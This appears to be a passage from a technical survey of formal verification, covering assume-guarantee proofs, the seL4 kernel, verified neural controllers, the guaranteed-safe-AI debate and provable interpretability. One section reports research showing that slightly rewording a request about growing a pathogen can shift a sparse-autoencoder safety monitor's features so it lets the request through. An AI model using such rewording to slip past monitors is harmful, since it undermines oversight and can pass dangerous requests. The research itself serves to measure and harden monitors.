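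A verifier can keep its bounds valid despite floating-point error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for this error on ordinary processors, but they do not claim this for graphics processors, which the fastest tools rely on. Even correctly rounded bounds may not hold for the deployed system if it performs the network's operations in a different order.

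To make a proof checkable, the verifier can write its list of cases to a file, with a short justification for each. For y = h1 − h2, the file would record the split on h2, the formulas 2x2 and x1 + x2, and the fact that neither input is negative. A separate program would confirm that the cases cover every input and that each justification is correct, using exact fractions to avoid rounding. This program would not have to search for the right splits, so it could be much simpler than the verifier and easier to trust. But the file grows with the number of cases, so a proof with 10^12 cases would be impractical to store.

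Ladner and colleagues say that requiring such proofs is a longer-term goal for the competition. Until then, the main protection against a false proof is agreement between tools written by different teams. On ACAS Xu, for example, three tools gave the same verdict on all 186 instances.

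## Proving parts separately, and what must be assumed about the world

Branch and bound divides the inputs into cases, but the verifier must still handle the entire network in each case. Another approach is to divide the system itself, prove something about each part separately, and combine the results. The adder proof did this with eight checks of a single full adder and a short argument about how the adders connect.

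Most parts work correctly only if the rest of the system behaves in certain ways. Assume-guarantee reasoning deals with this by proving each part correct under an assumption, then proving that another part guarantees that assumption.

### The assume-guarantee rule

Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ for the claim that any system containing component M and satisfying assumption A also has property P. For two components, the simplest rule is:

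1. ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩: M1 ensures P as long as A holds.
2. ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩: M2 ensures A, with no assumptions.
3. Therefore M1 and M2 together ensure P.

*Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) uses a simplified version of two-phase commit, a protocol that makes a group of database machines either all accept a change or all reject it. Every machine starts in a "working" state, from which it can either report that it is prepared or give up and reject the change. A coordinator then orders the machines to accept or to reject. The specification is that no machine rejects a change that another accepts.

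One way to split the proof is to assume that the coordinator orders acceptance only after every machine has reported, and never orders both acceptance and rejection. If some machine has accepted, then every machine must have reported first. A machine can report or give up only while it is working, and it stops working once it does either, so no machine that has reported ever gives up. The coordinator ordered acceptance, so it never orders rejection, and therefore no machine rejects the change.

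The second half of the proof considers only the coordinator and shows that the assumption holds. The coordinator keeps a list of the machines that have reported, checks that the list is complete before ordering acceptance, and afterwards repeats only the kind of order it gave first.

With 100 machines, this system has about 6 × 10^90 conceivable states, but the proof is the same for any number of machines. Each half of the proof relies on an invariant of one component, and Dardik and Kang prove that such local invariants combine into an invariant of the whole system. They also applied the method to a protocol used at the database company MongoDB that they say existing automatic tools cannot verify, though their own proof needed some human help.

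### When the costs add

A system of ten components with 1,000 states each can have up to 10^30 combinations of states. Suppose the components form a chain in which each relies only on the one before, and ten states are enough to describe each assumption. Checking one component separately means tracking its own state, the assumption it relies on and the assumption it must guarantee, which gives at most 1,000 × 10 × 10 = 100,000 combinations. The ten checks together cover at most a million. An eleventh component would multiply the whole system's combinations by 1,000 but add at most 100,000 to the total for the separate checks.

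This saving depends on the assumptions being simple. If the assumption about a component needs as many states as the component itself, splitting the proof gains nothing. *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008) tried every way of dividing a set of systems in two, with software generating the assumptions. This made it possible to verify larger systems than checking the whole at once in only a few cases, and those systems were only slightly larger. Păsăreanu and colleagues report improvements of several orders of magnitude in one case study, where a small part of the interface between the components was enough to prove the property. They note that these methods work best on well-structured systems with small interfaces.

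### A verified operating-system kernel

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and keeps other programs apart. Even one megabyte of memory has 2^8,388,608 possible contents, so checking a kernel state by state is out of the question.

Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built the seL4 kernel, reports in *Proof Statistics* that the first complete proof, from 2009, covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code and was 200,000 lines long. Designing, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, including developing new tools, and the group thinks it could repeat the work in under ten. Verifying the C code uncovered 144 bugs, compared with 16 found earlier through testing and student projects.

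A specification describes what each kernel operation must do, and the main proof shows that the C code does exactly that. On some processors, a further proof shows that the machine code matches the C code. Security properties proved about the specification, which is shorter and simpler, therefore also hold for the code. *Which code is verified?* explains that the whole proof fails unless every function the kernel calls has either a proof or an explicit assumption, so no function can be left out by accident.

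The kernel's guarantees can then serve as assumptions in other proofs. For example, seL4 stops one program from changing another's data without permission. An engineer verifying a program that runs on seL4 can rely on this guarantee instead of examining every other program on the same computer.

Inside the kernel, the parts are harder to verify separately because many invariants involve data that several operations share. The developers changed less than 5 percent of the code to add a faster way for programs to reply to messages, but repairing the proof took about a person-year.

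seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs leave open. They assume that the hardware works, that a few hundred lines of handwritten assembly code are correct, and that the startup code puts the kernel into a proper initial state. Devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets don't leak also ignores timing, so it doesn't rule out a program learning something from how long an operation takes.

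These assumptions matter in practice. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since 2009. Over the same period, its developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, including startup code and code that depended on assumptions about the hardware or the compiler.

### Cutting a neural network into parts

A neural network's layers run in order, so a verifier can split it between layers even though the network has no components with separate purposes. The verifier must prove some property of the numbers the first part passes on, and it assumes that property when checking the second part. Duong, Shriver and colleagues used this idea to build CoVeNN, a tool described in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (NeurIPS 2025). They mainly wanted to save memory, because the fastest verifiers run on graphics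 processors and stop when a large network exceeds the available memory.

CoVeNN runs an existing verifier on one part at a time:

1. Cut the network. CoVeNN prefers cuts that few numbers cross, and makes each part as large as the verifier can handle.
2. Bound the outputs of each part in turn by bound propagation, using the bounds from one part as the input range of the next.
3. Check whether the bounds on the last part prove the specification. If they do, stop.
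4. Otherwise, tighten the bounds at the cuts and check the last part again.

In their worked example, a network has two inputs, x1 between −2 and 2 and x2 between −1 and 1, and the specification is that output y1 is always greater than output y2. CoVeNN cuts the network in two at a layer with two neurons. These are the ranges it considers for them:

| Stage | First neuron | Second neuron | Proved? |
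|---|---|---|---|
| Initial bounds | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 | Yes |
| Range found by sampling | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 | No |
| Guess between the two | −3 to 3 | −5 to 5 | No |
| Corrected guess | −4 to 4 | −7 to 7 | Yes |

The initial bounds are valid but too loose to prove the specification. Sampling finds values the neurons take, but the true range may be wider. CoVeNN therefore picks a candidate range in between and runs the verifier to check it. The verifier cannot prove that the first neuron stays at or below 3, but it proves that the neuron exceeds 3 by at most 1, which gives an upper bound of 4. The same correction gives an upper bound of 7 for the second neuron. With these ranges, the verifier proves that y1 > y2.

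A bad guess costs time but doesn't make the proof unsound, because CoVeNN uses only ranges that the verifier has proved.

Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on seven networks with 20 robustness specifications each. Three were variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image and then rebuild it, and four were image classifiers of a type called ResNet. The table compares CoVeNN, using the verifier NeuralSAT on each part, with NeuralSAT working alone:

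| Network | Layers | Neurons | Proved by CoVeNN | Proved by NeuralSAT alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, base | 20 | 43,000 | 20 | 3 |
| VAE, wide | 20 | 86,000 | 19 | 0 |
| VAE, deep | 28 | 44,000 | 5 | 0 |
| ResNet6 | 20 | 283,000 | 11 | 11 |
| ResNet12 | 38 | 627,000 | 9 | 0 |
| ResNet18 | 56 | 700,000 | 18 | 0 |
| ResNet36 | 110 | 1,032,000 | 13 | 0 |
| Total | | | 95 | 14 |

CoVeNN proved nearly seven times as many specifications. It gained nothing on ResNet6, which it did not split into parts. α,β-CROWN proved 11 specifications on its own and 59 when CoVeNN ran it on each part, though Duong and colleagues note that they did not tune α,β-CROWN as its developers would. The tools left 42 of the 140 specifications unsettled, and none found a counterexample to any of them.

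These results mostly reflect a shortage of memory on one 24-gigabyte graphics card. α,β-CROWN did succeed on VGG16, which has far more parameters than any network in the table but is much shallower than ResNet36.

### How a loose interface loses the proof

CoVeNN bounds each neuron at the cut separately, which discards any relationship between the neurons. In the earlier example network, y = h1 − h2 and the true minimum of y is 0. If a verifier cuts this network after the hidden neurons and passes on only their ranges, it can prove only that y ≥ −1 when it checks the second part, the same bound that interval propagation gave.

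The ranges can't be tightened further, because each neuron reaches both ends of its range. A different interface solves the problem. The first part can guarantee that h1 ≥ h2, which is enough to prove y ≥ 0 in the second part. Finding such a relationship is hard in a layer with thousands of neurons.

In the experiments, CoVeNN proved only 45 specifications without step 4, compared with 95 with it. On the base VAE, tightening narrowed the ranges of about 91 percent of the neurons at the cut, by an average of about 31 percent. On the deep VAE, it narrowed the ranges of only about 8 percent, by about 5 percent, and 15 of the 20 attempts reached the time limit. When the bounds remain too loose, CoVeNN returns "unknown", even if the specification is true.

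### From a network to the device it controls

Proving that a controller's outputs stay within certain limits is useful only if those limits keep the device safe. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, connect the two kinds of proof through Vehicle, a language for writing specifications of neural networks. They divide the task in two:

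- The network N satisfies a specification ψ.
- For every function f that satisfies ψ, the whole system is safe with f as its controller.

A neural network verifier proves the first statement. People prove the second in an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof they write. The second proof covers infinitely many possible controllers and does not depend on the network's internals. If engineers retrain the network but keep the specification and the rest of the system the same, they have to repeat only the first proof.

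One of their examples is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. At each step, the wind speed changes by at most 1, and the car moves sideways by its own sideways velocity plus the new wind speed. A sensor then measures the car's distance from the centre of the road, with an error of at most 0.25. The network receives the new reading s1 and the previous reading s0, and returns a change in velocity, c. Its specification ψ is that whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25,

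|c + 2s1 − s0| < 1.25.

To see why this keeps the car on the road, let q be the sum of its position, sideways velocity and wind speed. If the wind stayed the same, q would be the car's next position. Since the wind speed changes by at most 1, the next position is within 1 of q.

Under the rules of motion, the new value of q equals c plus twice the new position minus the old position. ψ contains the same expression, but with sensor readings instead of true positions. Sensor errors can change its value by at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, so the new q is between −2 and 2. The car's next position is therefore between −3 and 3, and the next reading is between −3.25 and 3.25, so ψ applies again at the following step.

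If the car starts at rest in the centre with no wind, these bounds hold at the start and every step preserves them. They therefore form an invariant, so the car stays within 3 units of the centre forever, whatever the sequence of gusts. Tools that calculate the system's reachable states step by step usually give guarantees only for a limited time, which Daggitt and colleagues say rarely exceeds a few hundred steps.

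The second example is a device that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. The network receives the drug's current concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The specification requires that the current concentration plus the new dose's peak contribution not exceed a safe limit. For example, if the limit were 20 units and the current concentration were 12, the new dose could add at most 8 at its peak.

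The doses are far enough apart that the contribution from earlier doses is already falling when the next is given, so the total never exceeds the amount present at that moment plus the new dose's peak. A proof of about 1,200 lines in the theorem prover Rocq extends this to any number of doses. Daggitt and colleagues believe it is the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover to cover unlimited time for a continuously changing system with a neural controller.

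The theorem prover accepts the network's specification as an axiom instead of checking the first half of the argument, so the result depends on Vehicle and the neural network verifier being correct. Daggitt and colleagues expect verifiers will eventually produce proofs that the theorem prover can check, which would remove this assumption.

### The assumption that no proof removes

The car's safety also depends on the limits on the wind and the sensor error. If the wind speed could change by 2 in one step, the car could get almost 4 units from the centre, and the sensor could read more than 3.25. The network's specification does not cover such readings, so the proof would no longer guarantee anything about the car.

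Engineers could replace the assumption about the sensor with a proof based on its design, but that proof would need assumptions about its materials and manufacture. However far they continue, the last assumption describes the physical world, and only observation can support it. The dosing proof, for example, treats the body as a single volume of blood, and no proof in Rocq can establish how well this describes a particular patient. The seL4 project says of its own work that "some bottom level of assumptions about the physical world" will always remain.

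The problem is worse for systems that have to recognise things. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the output of a perception system may be turned into symbols, such as objects and the relations between them, before formal reasoning begins. A proof can then show that a car brakes whenever its software reports a pedestrian, but proving that the software reports every pedestrian requires first defining, in terms of pixels, which images contain one.

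### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Max Tegmark, Steve Omohundro and others propose using this kind of reasoning for advanced AI, in a research programme called guaranteed safe AI. It has three elements: a model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification according to the model. Their proposed applications include DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens and computer chips that provably work only in permitted places.

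Critics reply that mathematical proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has models of the world accurate enough for the guarantees people want. They point to the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in its software, but this did not prove that the landing would succeed. The critics cite an estimate that software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions.

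Biology is much harder to model. In 2022, researchers ran what was then one of the most advanced simulations of a cell, which covered 20 minutes in the life of a very simple one. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so we are far from being able to predict what an arbitrary piece of DNA would do to a person. The critics add that even a perfect proof about a machine's design doesn't show that the machine in front of you matches that design.

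The advocates mainly reply that they don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones to be verifiable. They also say that some of the criticism addresses claims they did not make. A DNA synthesis machine could refuse to make any sequence on a fixed list of dangerous ones without simulating a human body.

This reply is convincing for specifications about the machine itself. There are about 10^602 possible DNA sequences of 1,000 letters, but a proof that the software rejects every order containing a listed sequence doesn't have to examine them individually. The software compares strings of letters, and much more complicated programs, such as seL4, have been verified. The guarantee would still depend on assumptions about the hardware and on physical protection against someone replacing the software.

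The critics are right about the broader specification that nothing the machine makes will harm anyone, because the list may omit a dangerous sequence and no proof about the software can show that the list is complete. Redesigning the machine doesn't help, because the missing information is about biology.

The two sides disagree less about the proofs. Some advocates expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a mathematics PhD by 2026, and the critics accept that AI is likely to make proofs easier to produce. The critics see much less evidence that AI will soon help with world models and specifications, and the work published in 2026 has not removed the difficulty of producing them. Vehicle's examples are small controllers in simplified worlds, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, from October 2026, still describes the central challenge as combining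 guarantees about parts into a meaningful guarantee about a whole system. None of these results comes close to proving that a general-purpose AI will act safely in the world.

### Why "causes no harm" is hard to specify

Specifications are about a system's inputs and outputs, but harm usually depends on things that are neither.

An engineer could completely check that an electronic lock with one button and two states, open and closed, opens only after someone enters the right code. That specification is precise, but "the lock never causes harm" is not. Opening the lock could let in a burglar who has stolen the code, and keeping it closed could trap someone in a fire. Whether either action is harmful depends on who is at the door and what is happening in the building, and the lock has no information about either.

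A short rule such as "never harm anyone" is easy to write down but gives a verifier nothing to check. This difficulty is unrelated to the number of states, and it doesn't depend on Yao's claim that safe behaviour cannot be reduced to a manageable set of rules.

Giving the lock a camera and a smoke detector would let engineers write a better specification, but they would have to decide what counts as an emergency and how to weigh the risk of burglary against the risk of fire. For a chatbot, the relevant circumstances can include everything a reader later does with an answer. A true statement or a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context, so checking the accuracy of the chatbot's answers would not be enough.

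Engineers replace "causes no harm" with a property they can define, and that property may miss important kinds of harm. The vancomycin specification rules out an overdose, but a network that always chose a dose of zero would satisfy it and leave the patient's infection untreated. Engineers could add a minimum dose, but choosing the right one requires medical knowledge, and no verifier can check whether the list of requirements is complete.

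The developers of seL4 face a milder version of this problem. They still test code they have verified, partly to find out whether the specification describes what they wanted.

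## Whether a large network can be explained, and how explanations are proved

The proof that an adder works is short because engineers know what each part of an adder does. Without such knowledge of a trained neural network, verifiers treat its weights as plain numbers and compute bounds on its outputs. An explanation of how the network reaches its answers might allow shorter proofs that cover more inputs, but some critics argue that large networks are too big to explain.

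Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that anyone can reduce an advanced model's behaviour to an explanation that a person can keep in mind. They point out that the model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is smaller by a factor of a billion or more. If the behaviour could be compressed that much, the model might not have needed to be so large. They also argue that a short explanation leaves out the rare cases that fit no simple rule, and that the risks often lie in these cases.

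Past research adds to Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubts. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on a different dataset it responded most strongly to other kinds. A DeepMind team spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task in a 70-billion-parameter model, and the group performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns across many neurons, much as meteorologists study the weather without tracing molecules.

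Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues by contradiction. Suppose someone could fully explain an LLM by writing human-readable rules that describe its behaviour on all inputs. Those rules would amount to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s that applied if-then rules taken from interviews with specialists. Expert systems turned out to be much weaker than LLMs, so Cheng concludes that no such rules exist and that an LLM's valuable abilities are exactly the ones rules cannot capture.

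But the history of expert systems shows only what people managed to write down after interviewing specialists. An LLM is a program made of additions, multiplications and comparisons, so at least one set of discrete rules reproduces its behaviour exactly. That set is too long for anyone to understand. Even the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, has 124 million parameters, and reading them at one per second would take almost four years. Cheng's conclusion therefore depends on how short a set of rules must be to count as readable, which returns the argument to Hendrycks and Hiscott's file sizes.

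Both arguments concern complete explanations, from which a person could work out the model's output for every input. Proving a single property can be much easier. GPT-2 predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) at every position in a text. Its prediction after the fifth token never depends on the sixth, because its attention layers, which carry information between positions, give later positions no weight. This one-sentence proof covers every text and every setting of the parameters, even though nobody can fully explain GPT-2.

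That property comes from the architecture. Properties a network acquires in training are harder to prove, but even for these, the kilobyte limit applies only to human readers. Computers can check much longer proofs, such as the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026. Cheng accepts that partial explanations are valuable for safety, and Hendrycks and Hiscott don't rule out all further work on them.

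### Which functions have short descriptions

One compression argument proves that almost no function that takes a string of bits and returns one bit has a description much shorter than a table of its outputs. For example, there are 2^1,024 such functions with 10 input bits, and the table for each takes 1,024 bits. A description in any given language is also a string of bits, and each string can describe at most one function. There are fewer than 2^1,014 strings shorter than 1,014 bits, so fewer than one function in 1,000 has a description that saves more than ten bits. The same argument applies to functions with more inputs.

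Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that most functions of m bits need a circuit with about 2^m/m switches, which for 128 bits is more than 10^36. But the functions people want are seldom typical. For example, the highest bit of the sum of two 64-bit numbers also depends on 128 input bits, but a ripple-carry adder computes it with a few hundred gates.

GPT-2 is another exception. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights take up about 2 × 10^9 bits. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^94 possible prompts of 20 tokens, and a table of the most likely next token for each would take more than 10^95 bits. The weights encode the same information in nearly 10^86 times less space. GPT-2 therefore computes one of the rare functions with a comparatively short description, though Shannon's argument gives no reason to think that the weights are the shortest description.

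Nobody knows how much shorter than the network itself a description could be. File size is a poor guide, because a network with GPT-2's architecture and every weight set to 0 would have as large a file as GPT-2 but a trivial explanation. Cheng cites a "Complexity Gap Theorem", according to which any explanation significantly simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. Such a theorem has to measure a model's complexity by the length of its shortest possible description, which is unknown for a trained LLM.

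An explanation that fails on some inputs can still be useful if someone can prove how often it fails, or by how much.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on 151 small transformers they trained to pick the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. The 64^4 possible lists, about 16.8 million, are few enough to check them all and compare the results with shorter proofs. The models averaged 99.92 percent accuracy.

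They first worked out how one model does the task, then confirmed that the others work in the same way. A single attention head gives each number in the list a share, and the shares add up to 100 percent. A number's share is about 3.4 times that of a number one smaller. For the list 5, 9, 7, 8, the 9 gets about 72 percent, the 8 about 21 percent, the 7 about 6 percent and the 5 less than 1 percent. The rest of the model copies each number to the output in proportion to its share, so the 9 gets the highest score.

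Each of their proofs establishes a lower bound on a model's accuracy. It consists of a program that reads the weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number can never exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by how many arithmetic operations the program performs. They tried 102 strategies, including these:

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
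|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every list | 1.4 × 10^14 | 99.9% |
| Use the model's division into parts | 3.4 × 10^7 | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of each part | 2.1 × 10^6 | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2.1 × 10^6 | 34.9% |

The second proof relies on a fact about this architecture. If the model is right on certain lists that contain at most three different numbers, it is also right on every list that mixes them. The number of operations therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size and the square of the list's length. For lists of 20 numbers, running every case would mean trying about 10^36 lists, while 64^3 × 20^2 is only about 10^8. (The guarantee might be looser for longer lists.)

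The third proof uses more of the explanation. It treats the attention scores as depending only on the size of each number, and assumes that everything this leaves out has the worst possible effect. This makes the proof about one-sixteenth as long as the second, but the guarantee falls to 70.2 percent.

The refinement missing from the last row deals with quantities that two parts of the model share. Suppose a score is the sum of −y and y + e, where y can be anything from 0 to 10 and e is tiny. The sum is always e. Bounding the two parts separately gives a minimum of about −10, because it allows y to be 10 in one part and 0 in the other. Moving the average effect of y from the second part into the first before bounding them removes this error. In the experiment, doing so doubled the guarantee.

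The guarantees are averages, which can hide the rare cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott. A guarantee of 95.3 percent leaves about 790,000 lists on which the model might be wrong, although the models failed on only about 13,000. But a proof, unlike an ordinary explanation, has to account for every case the explanation leaves out, so omissions lower the guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends the method for judging explanations found by other means. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be higher for models that matched the explanation more closely.

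Small errors that follow no known pattern caused the most trouble. Several matrices combine to produce the attention scores, and each is close to a much simpler one. When Gross and colleagues simplified them separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large and the accuracy guarantee became worthless. A hundred errors of +1 or −1 can add up to 100, although if their signs are random the total is usually around 10. A proof must allow for 100 unless someone can show why the errors partly cancel.

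Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up. If they are right, this supports a version of the compression argument. A network could work reliably, and researchers could understand its main mechanism, even if no short proof exists that it works. These models had only one layer and 8,320 parameters, so the difficulty can arise in small networks.

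### Circuits that hold across a region

Many explanations of networks are circuits, which are subnetworks that researchers believe produce a particular behaviour. To find a circuit, researchers typically switch off components by setting them to zero or to an average value, and keep only those that the behaviour needs on a sample of inputs. The circuit may not match the network on inputs outside that sample.

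*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier to answer this. The method combines the full network and the circuit into one larger network and gives both the same input. It then uses the verifier, α,β-CROWN, to try to prove that their outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance anywhere in a small region around each image. The algorithm starts with the whole network, considers each component in turn, and removes it if the proof still succeeds without it.

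They compared this with the same algorithm using sampled inputs, on small image classifiers and 100 batches of images per dataset. Every circuit found with the verifier matched the network throughout the region. Most of the sampled circuits did not:

| Images | Sampled circuits that held | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Average time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
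| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Size is the number of neurons for the digits and the number of image filters for the other three. The proved circuits are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, so in these networks a circuit could be small and still hold across the region. Proving took longer than sampling, which took less than a second.

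The result also depends on what replaces the components outside the circuit. Those components may never produce zero in normal operation. Hadad and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which the circuit's output had to stay close to the network's for every combination of values that the missing components could take across the region. Between 33 and 63 percent of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed. All the circuits found with the verifier passed, and they were about the same size as the others.

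A smaller circuit is easier to understand, but removing components one at a time may not find the smallest. Suppose a network has three components that output the bits x2, x1 and x1, and it returns 1 when an odd number of these outputs are 1. The two copies of x1 cancel, so the network always returns x2. Removing any single component gives wrong answers, which makes all three look necessary, yet removing both copies of x1 together leaves the network's output unchanged. Hadad and colleagues prove that their algorithm avoids this problem if adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid, and they give conditions that guarantee this. Even then, a smaller circuit made of different components may exist, and finding the smallest is computationally hard in general.

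### A circuit built to be verified

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) tried to find exact circuits in a model the size of GPT-2 and mostly failed. The model had 144 attention heads but used simpler operations that a solver can handle. One task was to choose the single or double quotation mark that matched the opening one, and the other was to choose between a square and a curly closing bracket.

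Somani selected circuits on one set of prompts and tested them on new ones. The first bracket circuit got 247 of 256 new prompts right, and the second got 255 of 256. The third got all 512 right, but only because it included all 144 heads, so it explained very little. A 17-connection circuit for quotation marks missed one of 512 prompts.

These near misses support Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about rare cases. A circuit that is right 255 times out of 256 may look like a good explanation, but the claim that it always works is false. Both tasks amount to finding the opening mark and copying its type, so task difficulty does not explain the difference between the results. Somani attributes that difference to how the model distributes the two behaviours among its parts.

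Somani then modified the attention head that copies the quotation mark's type, replacing its selection step with a short program that depends only on which tokens appear and where. Training adjusted the head's remaining weights while every other parameter stayed fixed. The resulting circuit has three connections, which run from the input to an early layer, from that layer to the modified head, and from the head to the output.

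Somani verified four properties of this circuit for 1,280 listed prompts in 67 seconds. The circuit always chooses the right mark, and each connection is necessary for at least some prompts. Neither irrelevant changes to the text nor small changes to the numbers that enter the output step affect its choice.

As Somani acknowledges, a computer can check the first property just by running 1,280 prompts. The fourth property covers infinitely many internal states for each prompt. The output step gives each mark a score that is a weighted sum of several hundred numbers. If each number changes by at most ε, the gap between the two scores shrinks by at most ε times the total absolute difference between their weights. For example, if the gap is 3 and the differences add up to 200, the choice of mark cannot change for any ε below 0.015. In Somani's circuit, the lowest such limit for any prompt was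 just over 0.015, above the 0.01 that the specification required.

The proof covers only those prompts, and the solver found a short artificial input outside the list on which the circuit fails. The circuit also does not fully explain how the model closes quotations. Before the modification, Somani switched off the two heads in an earlier version of the circuit, and the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts because another route through the network was doing the same job.

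### Attention and features in language models

Other researchers have tried to prove claims about language models without rebuilding them. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts with an observation about one input, such as "this head gives most of its attention to the subject of the sentence". It then uses an elaborate form of zonotope to bound the attention weights when the numbers representing the input tokens change slightly.

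One test examined two heads in GPT-2's first layer that earlier researchers had identified as detecting repeated words. It used 60 sentences in which a name appears twice. When each number could change by up to 0.0005, one head's main target could be proved to stay the same in all 60 sentences, but the other's in only one. The label the two heads share is therefore much more dependable for the first.

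Across a wider set of tests with changes of up to 0.001, Zhang, Huang and colleagues certified 70.2 percent of attention targets in the first layer and 47.9 percent in the second. Their attacks failed to change 72.7 and 78.1 percent of the targets respectively, so the method certified nearly every target it could have in the first layer but may have missed many in the second. The results beyond the first layer are not strictly proofs, because they depend on an error term that the researchers estimated from samples and then enlarged as a precaution. However, their attacks found no wrong certificate in 450 tests.

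The regions are very small. According to Zhang, Huang and colleagues, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3 to 7 percent of the change needed to turn a token into its nearest neighbour. Each region therefore contains only one actual text, although it contains infinitely many points. A certificate of this kind shows that the observation is not a numerical accident, but it does not cover any rewording of the sentence.

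In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study how rewording a request affects sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which are separate networks that imitate part of a language model using recognisable features. A safety monitor could use these features to decide whether to block a request. In one of their examples, the main features of a request concern growing a pathogen. After a slight rewording, they concern workplace culture, so the monitor would let the request through.

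Such changes were common in the five model families they tested. They compared the 20 strongest features before and after an attack replaced one word with a synonym. For GPT-2's autoencoders, the overlap in the worst layer averaged 0.27 (1 means identical sets), or about eight or nine shared features. After another language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to 0.05, or about two shared features.

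An attack gives only a lower bound on how much the features can change. To bound the worst case, Ladner and Althoff enclose all possible rewordings in one set. For each word, they take the smallest convex set that contains the numerical representations of its synonyms, and they combine these sets across the sentence. A sentence of 20 words with five options each has about 10^14 versions, but 100 points are enough to describe a set that contains them all.

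Carrying this set through GPT-2's layers makes it too loose to be useful. Ladner and Althoff therefore build a new set for each layer around the internal states that sampled rewordings produce, and verify the features over that set. The new set covers infinitely many states, but it may miss some that other combinations of synonyms would produce, so the guarantee for a layer does not yet extend to every rewording of the sentence.

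Even within these sets, they could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features stay active in layer 6 of GPT-2. The true number may be higher, because the sets also contain states that no sentence produces. A change in the features may also be correct. GPT-2 itself predicts a different next token after 21 percent of the single-synonym replacements, so a faithful imitation would sometimes have to change too.

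Stable features alone would not make an explanation trustworthy, because an autoencoder that showed the same harmless features for every input would be stable but useless. Ladner and Althoff therefore also bound how far the autoencoder's output can be from the model's actual internal state. Training that took this bound into account reduced it by about 90 percent and left only about 14 features active at a time, but the number of provably stable features remained low.

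They hope to extend the guarantees to the whole model by proving that every possible output of one block lies within the set already verified for the next, much as CoVeNN joins the parts of an image classifier. The verified sets are currently too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6.

### Legible parts and narrower goals

Researchers still disagree about how well people can understand large models. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that the field misread some of its main evidence. A famous neuron in an early image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers took this as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that they share. The essay's working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters.

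Others are unconvinced. According to a newsroomamerica.com article (2026) about the essay, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models.

Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, has also published evidence that few neurons matter for any one input. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026), cites Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in one kind of language model increased the model's average error measure by only 2.9 percent. This suggests that much shorter descriptions are possible if they need to be right only on average. The average does not show what happened on rare inputs.

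If Cammarata is right, researchers will have much better material for proofs, but legible neurons alone would not be enough to prove strong guarantees. Gross and colleagues understood the main mechanism of their transformers well, but the best of their proofs that made full use of this understanding guaranteed only 70 percent accuracy.

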